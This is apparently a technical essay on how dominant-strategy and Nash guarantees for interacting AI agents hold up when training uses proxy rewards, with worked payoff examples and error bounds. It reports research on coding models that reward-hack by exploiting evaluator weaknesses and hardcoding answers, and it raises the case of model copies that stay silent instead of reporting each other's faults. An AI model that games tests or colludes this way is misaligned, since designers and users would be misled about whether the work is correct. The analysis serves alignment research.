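# Dominant-strategy and Nash guarantees for AI systems trained on proxy rewards

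## Dominant strategies, Nash equilibria and proxy rewards

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties. AI safety researchers use it to design training schemes in which AI systems interact. For example, two models may argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, one model may inspect another's work, or several models may report on the same facts and earn rewards that depend on how their reports compare. The designer wants a proof that the rewards favour the wanted behaviour, which is usually honesty. Under a dominant-strategy guarantee, that behaviour earns an agent the highest reward whatever the other agents do. Under a Nash guarantee, it does so if the other agents also behave as wanted.

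Dominant-strategy and Nash proofs both concern payoffs that the designer has written down. The AI system learns instead from a proxy reward, a score that a test program, a second model or a human rater gives after each attempt and that only roughly matches what the designer wants. A theorem about the written payoffs might not hold for a system trained on the proxy.

Mainstream work on language models already includes guarantees of this kind. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a game between two policies (rules by which a model picks its answers) in which the payoff depends on how often one policy's answers beat the other's in comparisons. The game has a single Nash equilibrium within a restricted set of policies, and the survey interprets the equilibrium policy as the aligned one. In a simplified version of the game, that policy wins at least half of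 its comparisons against any rival. The proof takes the preferences behind the comparisons as given, so if they favour confident errors over hesitant but correct answers, the equilibrium policy will make confident errors.

### Games, strategies and best replies

A game G = (N, S, u) consists of a set of players N, the players' strategy sets S, and their payoff functions u. Each player's payoff function assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what the player does in every situation it may face. If each player moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is an action. A player may also randomise over its actions, which is called a mixed strategy. Below, s and s′ are two strategies of one player, t stands for the strategies of everyone else, and u(s, t) is that player's payoff.

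Suppose two AI agents each write half of one program. Each agent either works honestly (H) or cuts corners (C), without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives payoffs for two versions of this game. Both versions are symmetric, so the table lists only one agent's payoff in each case.

| Own action | Partner's action | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 5 | 5 |
| C | H | 3 | 3 |
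| H | C | 4 | 0 |
| C | C | 1 | 2 |

A strategy s is a best reply to t when no other strategy has a higher payoff against t, that is, when u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every s′. Against an honest partner, H is the best reply in both games, with a payoff of 5 compared with 3 for C. Against a partner that cuts corners, H is still the best reply in Game A (4 compared with 1), but C is the best reply in Game B (2 compared with 0).

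A strategy s is strictly dominant when it gives its player a higher payoff than any other strategy, whatever the other players do: u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every s′ other than s and every t. H is strictly dominant in Game A, while Game B has no dominant strategy.

A strategy s weakly dominates s′ when it never yields less and sometimes yields more: u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every t, with > for at least one t. Suppose each agent gets 1 if both are honest and 0 otherwise. H is then weakly dominant, but if both agents cut corners, neither gains by switching to H alone. Both cutting corners is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, which would be impossible if H were strictly dominant.

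A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If s is one player's strategy and t is the other players' strategies, the condition is u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every s′, and the same must hold for every other player. The equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by deviating alone, so that > replaces ≥ for every s′ other than s. Game A has one equilibrium, (H,H). Game B has two strict equilibria, (H,H) and (C,C), and both agents are better off in (H,H), where each gets 5, than in (C,C), where each gets 2. Game B also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent is honest half the time. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is a looser notion, a player can gain by deviating alone, but never more than ε.

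The margin of a guarantee limits how much reward error the guarantee can withstand. It is the smallest payoff lead of the guaranteed strategy over its alternatives in the cases that the guarantee covers: m = min [u(s, t) − u(s′, t)]. For a dominance guarantee, the minimum is over every alternative s′ and every t. For a Nash guarantee, t is fixed at equilibrium play, and the minimum is over each player's alternatives. In Game A, H leads by 2 against an honest partner and by 3 against a corner-cutter, so the dominance margin is 2. The equilibrium (H,H) has a margin of 2 in both games, and so does the unwanted equilibrium (C,C) in Game B. Dominance that is only weak has a margin of zero.

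An agent's own rewards are the same in Games A and B as long as its partner is honest, as the first two rows of the table show. The games differ only off-path, in combinations of actions that do not occur when everyone plays the equilibrium, so a designer cannot tell from a log of honest runs which game the agents are in. Even if an agent cuts corners once beside an honest partner, it gets 3 in either game, and the designer could identify the game only from the partner's reward, which is 4 in one and 0 in the other.

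This blind spot affects systems that learn by copying demonstrations. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) examines how much a player could gain by deviating when the other players are imperfect copies of experts. If the experts' strategies are at least weakly dominant, the copies form an ε-Nash equilibrium once the copying error falls below a fixed multiple of ε. For a broader class of games, the paper gives only a trivial bound. The example shows why dominance matters. When H is dominant, a small error by one agent doesn't change the other's best reply, but without dominance, a change in one agent's strategy can make a quite different strategy the best reply.

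Two other solution concepts apply when players move in order or hold private information. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies optimally. The first player anticipates this reply when choosing its strategy, so the result depends on who moves first and whether the commitment is binding.

In a Bayesian game, players have private information, for instance about their own payoffs, and share stated beliefs about what information the others may have. Each player's plan names an action for every piece of information the player might have. The plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, if each is optimal on average under those beliefs, given the other players' plans.

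Designers of reporting schemes often call a scheme "incentive compatible" when honest reporting is optimal. The term can mean that honesty is a dominant strategy or that it is optimal only in equilibrium, so it is worth checking which one a paper proves.

### What each guarantee requires of the players

A dominance guarantee requires only that each player pursue its own payoff. According to a lemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a strategy is strictly dominated if and only if no belief about the other players makes it a best reply. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to its partner being honest. In Game A, the expected payoff is 4 + p for honest work and 1 + 2p for cutting corners. The difference is 3 − p, which is always at least 2, so honest work is the agent's best choice whatever it believes about its partner.

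In Game B, an agent's best action depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to be honest with probability p, honest work (H) yields 5p in expectation and cutting corners (C) yields 2 + p, so H is better only when p exceeds one half. Suppose one agent expects honesty and the other expects cut corners. The first plays H, the second plays C, and they receive 0 and 3. Each has chosen the best response to its own expectation, but the outcome is not an equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality, where each agent is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, doesn't prevent this, because neither action is strictly dominated and so neither can be ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such common knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash play, although people widely assume one or the other.

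Correct expectations about the other players do suffice. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that if every player is rational, knows its own payoff function and knows what the others have chosen, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. A player is rational in this sense if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. The result follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium, and the demanding condition is knowing the others' choices.

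Their main theorems replace that knowledge with conjectures, meaning the probabilities that players assign to one another's actions. If two players both know the two payoff functions, know each other to be rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the players must also share a common prior (their probabilities differ only because their information differs), and the conjectures must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger also note that these theorems require every player to know all the payoff functions, not only its own. This is a strong condition for AI agents whose rewards may come from different developers.

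These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. The theorems also concern the players' conjectures, and their actions may still fail to form an equilibrium. For example, if each agent in Game B expects the other to be honest with probability one half, and both know all this, every condition of the two-player theorem holds. Both agents are then indifferent between H and C, so they may still end up with H against C.

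Critics of the Nash equilibrium have long asked how players can form correct expectations when they can't see one another's choices. The usual answer is a shared history or culture. The nearest counterpart for AI agents is joint training, in which each agent adapts to what its partner actually does. But the resulting expectations fit the partner the agent trained with. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two independent training runs settle on different conventions, both optimal, with a full return of 1. If an agent from one run were paired with an agent from the other, they would have the wrong expectations of each other, and neither run's results would reveal the problem. Strict dominance avoids this problem because an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, which is the main reason to prefer it when a designer can get it.

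Dominance requires one assumption about beliefs, that a player treats the others' choices as independent of its own. The standard counterexample is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defection is strictly dominant, but a player who believes the other will match its choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Such a belief could be reasonable for two copies of the same model. In Game A it would do no harm, since matched honesty yields 5 and matched corner-cutting yields 1. It could do harm where two copies inspect each other, the designer wants each to report the other's faults, and both get more from mutual silence than from mutual reporting.

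### True payoff and proxy reward

The true payoff u expresses what the designer wants as a number for each combination of the agents' actions. Training uses the proxy reward r instead. The reward error δ = max |r(s, t) − u(s, t)| is the largest gap between the two over all players and all combinations of actions.

When training a coding agent, for example, the designer wants programs that do what the task requires. Checking this by hand is slow, so the designer writes automatic tests and rewards the agent when its program passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how such tests pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones. Training then reinforces whatever produced the wrong programs that passed and discourages whatever produced the correct ones that failed.

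Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, observed the first kind of error at full scale. They trained four open-weight models by reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from an evaluator with known weaknesses, plus a bonus for correct formatting. A stricter evaluator checked the same programs but did not affect the reward. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the rewarded pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. The two pass rates also diverged in all four models when the prompt did not mention the weaknesses but the models had learned about them from documents earlier in training.

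These were fairly small models, and the experimenters supplied the knowledge of the weaknesses, so the runs give little evidence about how often a model would discover such weaknesses unaided. In the notation above, let a program's true payoff be 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it does not. A single wrong program that passes then makes δ equal to 1, its largest possible value, even if such programs are rare at first. The runs do show that once the models had the knowledge, reinforcement learning moved them towards such programs, which then became more common.

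Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a similar gap in coding agents that were already trained. Each of their 30 tasks has visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in almost every case, but even the strongest models did worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though with a lot of scatter. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. The visible pass rate misleads the designer equally in either case.

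The hidden tests and the strict evaluator are also proxies, though better ones, and a designer seldom has the true payoff to compare them against. In the runs without prompt descriptions, two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained sometimes passed the strict evaluator, mainly by hardcoding the expected answers.

### Three separate questions

Suppose that the true payoffs of the two programming agents are those of Game A. The designer proves that honesty is strictly dominant and begins training. However, the tests run on the joint program. When one half is shoddy, the program fails and the honest agent receives 0, although its true payoff is 4. When both halves are shoddy, they fit together well enough to pass a few tests, and each agent receives 2, although its true payoff is 1. The agents are therefore training on Game B rather than Game A.

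In this case the dominance guarantee fails under the proxy. The reward error is 4, twice the margin, and H no longer gives the highest reward against a partner that cuts corners. A Nash guarantee remains, since (H,H) is still a strict equilibrium with the same margin as before. The proof about Game A is correct, and runs in which both agents are honest look just as the designer expected.

A proof that (H,H) is an equilibrium does not show that training will reach it. In Game B, the agents may instead settle on (C,C), which is also an equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its action alone. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and how they learn.

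Even agents that reach the guaranteed behaviour may serve the designer badly. Equilibrium concerns each player's own payoff, and *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) gives the example of a cartel, which is stable for its members and harmful to everybody else. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves that even games in which all players receive the same payoff can have equilibria arbitrarily far below the best attainable result. Dominant strategies can also lead to poor outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who follow them get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. With a proxy reward, the agents may also score very well on the proxy while the designer gets almost nothing, as with the coding models whose pass rates climbed while their programs kept failing the strict evaluator.

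## How large a reward error each guarantee survives

In the programming example, a reward error of 4 broke a dominance guarantee that had a margin of 2 but did not reduce the Nash guarantee's margin. Whether a guarantee survives depends on the error's size and on which rewards it affects.

### The 2δ bound

Suppose the agents reach an exact Nash equilibrium of the proxy game, in which one agent plays s and the others play t. No alternative s′ earns this agent a higher proxy reward, so r(s′, t) ≤ r(s, t). The true payoff of s′ is at most δ above its proxy reward, and the true payoff of s is at most δ below its own. Therefore

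u(s′, t) − u(s, t) ≤ [r(s′, t) + δ] − [r(s, t) − δ] ≤ 2δ.

If each agent's proxy reward is always within δ of its true payoff, every Nash equilibrium of the proxy game is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2δ in true payoff by deviating alone. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) states this as a lemma for games whose payoffs come from simulation. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues prove the reverse, that every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the proxy game. Both results hold for mixed strategies too, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest error. Training seldom ends in an exact equilibrium, but if no agent could gain more than ε in proxy reward by deviating alone, a lemma in *Flows and Decompositions of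 Games* (2010) gives a bound of 2δ + ε.

No smaller multiple of δ can replace the 2δ bound. If the proxy in Game A gives both agents 4 instead of 5 for H against H, and 4 instead of 3 for C against H, then δ is 1. The proxy game now has an equilibrium in which one agent cuts corners and the other works honestly. The corner-cutter earns 4 whichever action it takes, and the honest agent would drop from 4 to 1 by cutting corners as well. In true payoffs, the corner-cutter gets 3 but would get 5 from honest work, so it forgoes exactly 2, which is 2δ.

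The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) calls a combination of strategies a "spurious equilibrium" if it is an equilibrium of the estimated game but not of the true one. For the programming agents, (C,C) was a spurious equilibrium. With δ at 4, the bound implies that each agent can truly gain at most 8 by deviating. The actual gain is 3, because when the other agent cuts corners, honest work gives a true reward of 4 and cutting corners gives 1.

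The bound limits how much an agent could gain by deviating, but not how far the agents' behaviour can move. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives an example in which two agents each choose X or Y. Agent 1 gets 0 from X. From Y it gets 1 if Agent 2 plays X and a tiny amount, say 0.01, if Agent 2 plays Y. Y is therefore strictly dominant for Agent 1. Agent 2 does best by matching Agent 1's choice, so both play Y and Agent 2 gets 2. If a reward error of 0.02 changes the 0.01 to −0.01, the only equilibrium is a mixed one in which Agent 1 plays Y a third of the time. Agent 1 loses less than 0.02 in true payoff by playing the new equilibrium instead of Y, but Agent 2's expected payoff falls from 2 to two thirds.

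### The margin rule

A designer who wants the guaranteed behaviour itself to survive needs a condition on the margin m. Let s be the guaranteed strategy and t any combination of the others' strategies that the guarantee covers. Then

r(s, t) − r(s′, t) ≥ [u(s, t) − δ] − [u(s′, t) + δ] ≥ m − 2δ.

If m exceeds 2δ, the guaranteed strategy still earns a higher proxy reward than any alternative, by at least m − 2δ. The same calculation applies to dominant-strategy and Nash guarantees.

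Since m is 2 in Game A, honesty stays strictly dominant under any reward error below 1. With an error of 0.4, its proxy reward is still at least 1.2 higher than that of cutting corners. In Game B, (H,H) remains an equilibrium under any error below 1, but so does the unwanted (C,C). An error slightly above 1 can break the guarantees. Suppose that in either game the proxy lowers the reward for H against H to 3.9 and raises the reward for C against H to 4.1. Game A then has two pure equilibria, each with one honest agent and one corner-cutter. The result is worse in Game B, where cutting corners becomes strictly dominant and (C,C) is the only equilibrium.

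*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2020) defines an equilibrium's margin of robustness as the size of the smallest payoff change that breaks it. If size means the largest change to any single payoff, the margin is m/2. The paper notes that the most robust equilibrium may not rank highest by other standards. In Game B, the two pure equilibria are equally robust, although both agents do better in (H,H).

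The rule also works in reverse, because the calculation is symmetric in u and r. If the guaranteed strategy leads by more than 2δ in proxy reward, it also leads in true payoff. This version is more practical because a designer can measure proxy rewards directly, but the designer still needs a reliable upper bound on δ, which can't be found from proxy rewards alone.

When margins are small, a small reward error can leave the group much worse off. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies an agent that can no longer observe one partner's action and must act on a proxy payoff that leaves this partner out. The partner's action never changes the agent's payoff by more than ε. Even so, the paper constructs games in which every Nash equilibrium under the proxy can be arbitrarily bad for the group, whichever reasonable method computes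 the proxy, such as taking the highest, lowest or average possible payoff. This result is consistent with the margin rule. A proxy that stays within the range of possible payoffs has an error of at most ε, so the good equilibria in those games must have had margins of 2ε or less.

A positive margin also requires the alternatives to be distinct. Suppose an agent chooses an effort level anywhere between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. Full effort is optimal, but the margin is zero because effort levels just below 1 earn almost as much. A proxy that overstates the reward for 0.999 by 0.002 makes that level the best choice. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) shows that when strategies vary continuously like this, an arbitrarily small error in one player's payoff can destroy any equilibrium. The paper therefore measures errors by how much they change the slope of the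 payoff, which is the rate at which a player's payoff changes as it adjusts its strategy. An equilibrium is robust in this sense if any change a player can make to its strategy immediately lowers that player's payoff at a nonzero rate. Full effort is robust in this sense, since the agent loses one unit of payoff per unit of effort it withholds. The 2δ bound still holds with continuous strategies because its derivation doesn't assume a finite list of actions.

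### Bounds that depend on the equilibrium

The worst-case bound is often too loose to be useful. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a single wrong program that passes the tests makes δ equal to 1. The bound on an agent's gain is then 2, although no agent can gain more than 1.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, derive tighter bounds that depend on the equilibrium. They study games between a network's attacker and its defender, where estimating the payoff of each pair of strategies takes many simulator runs. Their method simulates the pairs that matter most for the equilibrium and predicts the remaining payoffs with a learned model. Some predictions are badly wrong, and the 2δ bound depends only on the largest error, even if that error is for a pair of strategies that neither side would use.

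For each of a player's own actions, the average absolute error weights each error by the probability that the opponent plays the action concerned. Twice the largest of these averages replaces 2δ, so errors against actions the opponent never plays don't count. A sharper version replaces 2δ with the largest average plus the average error on the strategy the player actually uses.

The tightest version also takes account of the direction of the errors. When s is the equilibrium strategy and the others play t, the possible true gain is at most

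max [u(s′, t) − r(s′, t)] + [r(s, t) − u(s, t)],

where the maximum is over all the player's strategies s′, and the terms are averages if t is mixed. Only two kinds of error can therefore do harm: a proxy that undervalues a deviation, and a proxy that overvalues the equilibrium strategy.

In the programming example, Game B was the proxy for Game A. The two games give the same rewards whenever the partner is honest, so the relevant errors at (H,H) are all zero. The signed bound there is 0, and (H,H) is an exact equilibrium of both games. At (C,C), the proxy undervalues honesty by 4 and overvalues cutting corners by 1, so the signed bound is 5. The worst-case bound is 8 at both (H,H) and (C,C).

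Lanier and colleagues tested the bounds in 240 runs on three artificial games whose true payoffs they knew, with 21 strategies on each side. Every bound held in every run. The signed bound, plus a term for the solver's inaccuracy, averaged 0.25 times the worst-case bound. It overestimated the actual gain from deviating by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the worst-case bound.

The number of payoffs that can matter depends on how many strategies each side uses in equilibrium. If the defender has n strategies and uses a of them, and the attacker has k and uses b, then nb + ka − ab payoffs can matter. In two of the games, each side used 2 of its 21 strategies, and only 80 of the 441 strategy pairs mattered. In a game of dividing soldiers among battlefields, each side used 12 strategies, and 360 pairs mattered. The tighter bounds therefore help much less when an equilibrium uses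 many strategies.

The algebra holds whatever the source of the error, so it also applies to proxy rewards, but the experimental ratios may not carry over. The errors in these runs came from sampling and prediction, and more simulation would have reduced them, whereas running a flawed test suite more often does not correct its flaws. The signed bound also contains the true payoffs, so it can diagnose an equilibrium only where those are known. Where they are not, Lanier and colleagues offer a certificate that requires simulating the strategies the equilibrium uses and assumes the maximum payoff for every deviation that has not been simulated. A designer could similarly assume the maximum payoff for every deviation whose true payoff nobody has checked. The weighting does not help with dominance, which covers every combination of the others' actions, including those that no equilibrium contains.

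### Errors that change no comparison

Some reward errors are harmless at any size. Suppose a rater, perhaps out of sympathy, adds 10 points to an agent's reward whenever its partner cuts corners. In Game A, the agent's reward with such a partner rises from 4 to 14 for honest work and from 1 to 11 for cutting corners. The error is five times the margin, but honest work still earns 3 points more. The agent's choice doesn't change because it compares only its own actions, and both get the same bonus.

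Adding any function h(t) of the others' actions to a player's payoff doesn't change how the player's own actions compare, since h(t) cancels in r(s, t) − r(s′, t). *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls two games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent. They have the same best replies, Nash equilibria and dominant strategies.

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number is harmless too. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that among transformations that change each payoff separately, only these two operations and their combinations are safe in every game. Other errors may be harmless in a particular game, for instance because the margin is large enough. But a designer who knows only that the proxy is an increasing function of the true payoff can't assume that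 it preserves mixed equilibria or best replies to mixed strategies.

A bonus that depends on the agent's own action is much more dangerous. In Game A, a rater might give 4 extra points for the polished look of corner-cut work, an error less than half the size of the harmless one. Cutting corners would then earn 7 beside an honest partner and 5 beside a corner-cutter, compared with 5 and 4 for honest work, so cutting corners would be strictly dominant.

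Candogan and colleagues use a measure that separates the two cases. Their maximum pairwise difference, written d here, compares how much a player gains by switching strategy in one game with how much it gains from the same switch in the other:

d = max |[r(s′, t) − r(s, t)] − [u(s′, t) − u(s, t)]|.

A bonus that depends only on the others' actions gives d = 0, because it cancels when an agent compares its own actions. Reward shaping, which deliberately adds harmless terms to a reward, relies on the same cancellation. A strict guarantee survives whenever m exceeds d, and since d is at most 2δ, m > d is a better test than m > 2δ. However, d also counts a change of scale as an error. Doubling every reward in Game A changes no comparison but gives d = 3, which exceeds the margin of 2. A designer should therefore rescale the rewards to match the payoffs as closely as possible before applying the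 test.

Harmless errors can still mislead a designer who compares total scores. With the 10-point bonus added to Game B, each agent gets 12 in (C,C) and 5 in (H,H). Both are still equilibria, but the unwanted one, (C,C), now has the higher score.

### Errors in an agent's own reward and in the other agents' rewards

Dominant-strategy and Nash guarantees differ most in whose rewards have to be right. Whether honesty is dominant for Agent 1 depends only on Agent 1's reward, so errors of any size in Agent 2's reward can't affect it, whereas a Nash guarantee depends on every agent's reward.

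Suppose the proxy gives Agent 2 a reward of 6 instead of 3 for cutting corners beside an honest partner. Agent 2 now prefers to cut corners when Agent 1 is honest. In Game A, only Agent 2's behaviour changes. Agent 1 stays honest, because honesty is still its best choice, and receives 4. In Game B, cutting corners becomes dominant for Agent 2, and Agent 1's best reply is to cut corners too, so the error in Agent 2's reward changes the behaviour of both agents.

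Dominance is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, however, because the agent's own reward must rank the guaranteed action first against every combination of the others' actions, including combinations that never occur in training. With five agents and three actions each, the other four agents have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of actions. The guaranteed action must beat two alternatives in each of them, which makes 162 comparisons for one agent. A pure Nash equilibrium requires only 2 comparisons for the same agent, because the others' actions are fixed.

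To see how much this matters, suppose that the proxy reverses each comparison with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest.

| What has to hold | Comparisons | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's best reply in equilibrium | 2 | 98% |
| The whole equilibrium, for five agents | 10 | 90% |
| One agent's dominant strategy | 162 | 20% |
| Dominant strategies for all five agents | 810 | 0.03% |

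The assumption that errors are independent is only illustrative. Real reward errors tend to have common causes, such as a gap in a test suite, which may reverse dozens of comparisons together or none. For the same average error rate, the chance that all 162 comparisons hold would then usually be higher than 20%. Reversals are also less likely where the true lead is large. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on these assumptions. For dominance, it triples with every additional three-action agent, while for one agent in a pure Nash equilibrium it stays at 2.

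*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies rewards learned from human preferences, similarly finds that data on the equilibrium alone is not enough to learn a Nash equilibrium. Learning an approximate one is possible if the data also covers every deviation by a single agent. A designer who has only logs of honest behaviour has no data on these deviations.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study learning from preference data when someone has tampered with part of it. They measure the error by the share of samples corrupted, each of which may be arbitrarily wrong, and the result by the total that the agents could gain from deviating alone. If the data covers the equilibrium and its single-agent deviations, their bound on this gain grows with the square root of the corrupted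 share, so cutting the share to a quarter halves that part of the bound. If the data covers all relevant behaviour well, the bound grows almost in proportion to the share, which is much better when the share is small. These results assume that rewards are linear in known features, and the algorithms that find Nash equilibria are too slow for practical use. Nika and colleagues also offer a faster approach, but it finds a weaker kind of equilibrium.

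In the extreme case, the proxy rewards are pure noise, unrelated to the true payoffs, and every ranking of an agent's actions is equally likely. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) shows that an agent with two actions would then have a strictly dominant one with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ when its opponent has n actions. That is 1 in 2 for two opposing actions and 1 in 512 for ten. Pure Nash equilibria are far more common. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) reports that their number in large random games approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which implies a chance of about 63% that at least one exists. However, it may not be the equilibrium the designer wants. With five agents and three actions each, any particular combination of actions has only a 1 in 243 chance of being an equilibrium.

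### Iterated dominance

A guarantee can lose dominance and still be stronger than a bare Nash guarantee. Suppose Agent 1's reward for H against C in Game A falls from 4 to 0 and nothing else changes. If Agent 2 cuts corners, Agent 1 gets 1 for doing the same and 0 for honest work, so honesty is no longer dominant for Agent 1. But (H,H) is still an equilibrium with a margin of 2, because neither agent's rewards against an honest partner have changed.

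(H,H) is also the only equilibrium. Honesty is still strictly dominant for Agent 2, so we can rule out Agent 2 cutting corners. Against an honest partner, Agent 1 gets 5 for honest work and 3 for cutting corners, so we can rule out Agent 1 cutting corners too. This procedure, called iterated elimination of dominated strategies, removes strictly dominated actions and then repeats on the smaller game. In Game A, it requires three of the four comparisons to be right. Dominance for both agents requires all four, while two are enough to make (H,H) an equilibrium.

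Iterated dominance thus tolerates an error that ordinary dominance doesn't, but unlike ordinary dominance, it doesn't protect against errors in other agents' rewards. If the proxy also gives Agent 2 a reward of 6 for C against H, Agent 2 has no dominant action and the elimination can't start. The game then has no pure equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, Agent 1 is honest three quarters of the time and Agent 2 one third of the time. If both agents instead have the faulty reward of 0 for honest work beside a corner-cutter, (C,C) becomes a second equilibrium, as in Game B. Iterated dominance also requires Agent 1 to expect Agent 2 to be honest, which depends on what Agent 1 believes about Agent 2's reward.

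Games that iterated elimination can solve are less rare than games with dominant strategies. In the random games of Alon and colleagues, elimination leaves a single outcome in about 35% of cases when one player has two actions and the other has ten. As the number of actions grows, this share falls towards zero and the solvable games tend to need more rounds. Each additional round depends on the rewards used in all earlier rounds and on the players' ability to follow the reasoning. Alon and colleagues re-examined data from an online experiment in which people played 200 random games with three actions per player. Participants usually chose the equilibrium action when finding it took one or two rounds of elimination, but did so significantly less often when it took three or more. AI agents may reason further than these participants, but more careful reasoning would not correct a wrong reward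 in an earlier round.

### Weak dominance and mixed equilibria

A weakly dominant strategy has a margin of zero, so the margin rule doesn't guarantee that it survives any reward error. In the earlier game, each agent gets 1 if both are honest and 0 otherwise, so an agent whose partner cuts corners (C) gets 0 whatever it does. If the proxy raises the reward for C against C from 0 to 0.01, cutting corners becomes the better response to C, and honesty is no longer dominant. (C,C) was already an equilibrium, but it is now a strict one, so an agent that switched back to honesty alone would lose reward.

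The equilibrium (H,H) in the same game has a margin of 1, so it survives any reward error below one half. Weak dominance is a stronger claim about the true payoffs than Nash equilibrium, but here a tiny error destroys it. Anyone who relies on a proof of dominance should check whether the inequalities are strict and, if not, which ties they allow.

When payoffs tie, a small change to them can also alter the number of equilibria. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) gives an example in which a slight payoff change leaves two equilibria and the opposite change produces four. The cause is an equilibrium that is not quasi-strict, meaning some player has an equally good reply that it never uses. Any error that favours the unused reply gives the player a reason to switch.

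In a mixed equilibrium every player is indifferent between the actions it randomises over, so the margin is zero here too. A small error usually shifts the probabilities without eliminating the equilibrium. In Game B, let a be H's lead over C against an honest partner, and b be C's lead over H against a corner-cutter. An agent is indifferent when its partner is honest with probability p = b/(a + b). Both leads are 2, so p is one half. If the proxy raises Agent 2's reward for C against C from 2 to 3, then b becomes 3 for Agent 2, and Agent 1 must be honest with probability 3/5 to keep Agent 2 indifferent. Agent 2's own probability stays at one half because it depends on Agent 1's rewards.

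In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's behaviour thus depends on the other agent's rewards, and changing those rewards can have an unexpected effect. In this example, rewarding Agent 2 more for cutting corners makes Agent 1 honest more often. A designer who relies on a mixed equilibrium, as some auditing schemes do, has to get the other side's rewards right to predict how often an agent will be honest.

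How far the probabilities move depends on the size of the error relative to the leads. If both leads were 0.02, an error of 0.01 would shift Agent 1's probability from 1/2 to 3/5, just as an error of 1 does in Game B. In general, an approximate equilibrium need not lie close to a true one. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2010) show that it does in games where small payoff changes move the equilibria only slightly, even when the analyst knows only a perturbed version of the payoffs.

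Mixed equilibria are also sensitive to wrong expectations about what others do. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) examines large populations in which players slightly misjudge how many others choose each action. Strict pure equilibria survive both these mistakes and sufficiently small payoff errors. In games where each player does better by choosing the less common of two actions, the mixed equilibrium does not survive the misjudgement, because even a slight error gives a player a definite preference for one action.

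## When agents are unsure of each other's rewards

By the margin rule, (H,H) remains a strict equilibrium of Game B under any reward error below 1. But an agent has reason to be honest only if it expects its partner to be honest, and that expectation depends on what it believes about its partner's rewards. A small doubt about one agent's rewards can therefore make a Nash guarantee fail, even when every reward is almost certainly right.

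### Belief thresholds

In Game B, H is a best reply only for an agent that thinks its partner is honest with probability of at least 1/2. This threshold depends on g, H's lead over C beside an honest partner, and l, C's lead over H beside a corner-cutter. If the partner is honest with probability p, H beats C on average by gp − l(1 − p), so it is a best reply only when

p ≥ l/(g + l).

In Game B, g and l are both 2. An error of 0.5 in the worst direction changes the rewards of 5 and 3 to 4.5 and 3.5, which reduces g to 1, and changes the rewards of 0 and 2 to −0.5 and 2.5, which increases l to 3. The threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (H,H) is still a strict equilibrium, but an agent that thinks its partner is honest with probability 0.7 cuts corners, though it would be honest under the true payoffs.

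For any worst-case error δ in Game B, the threshold is (1 + δ)/2. It rises with δ and reaches 1 when δ reaches the limit set by the margin rule, so honesty requires increasing confidence in the partner well before the equilibrium fails.

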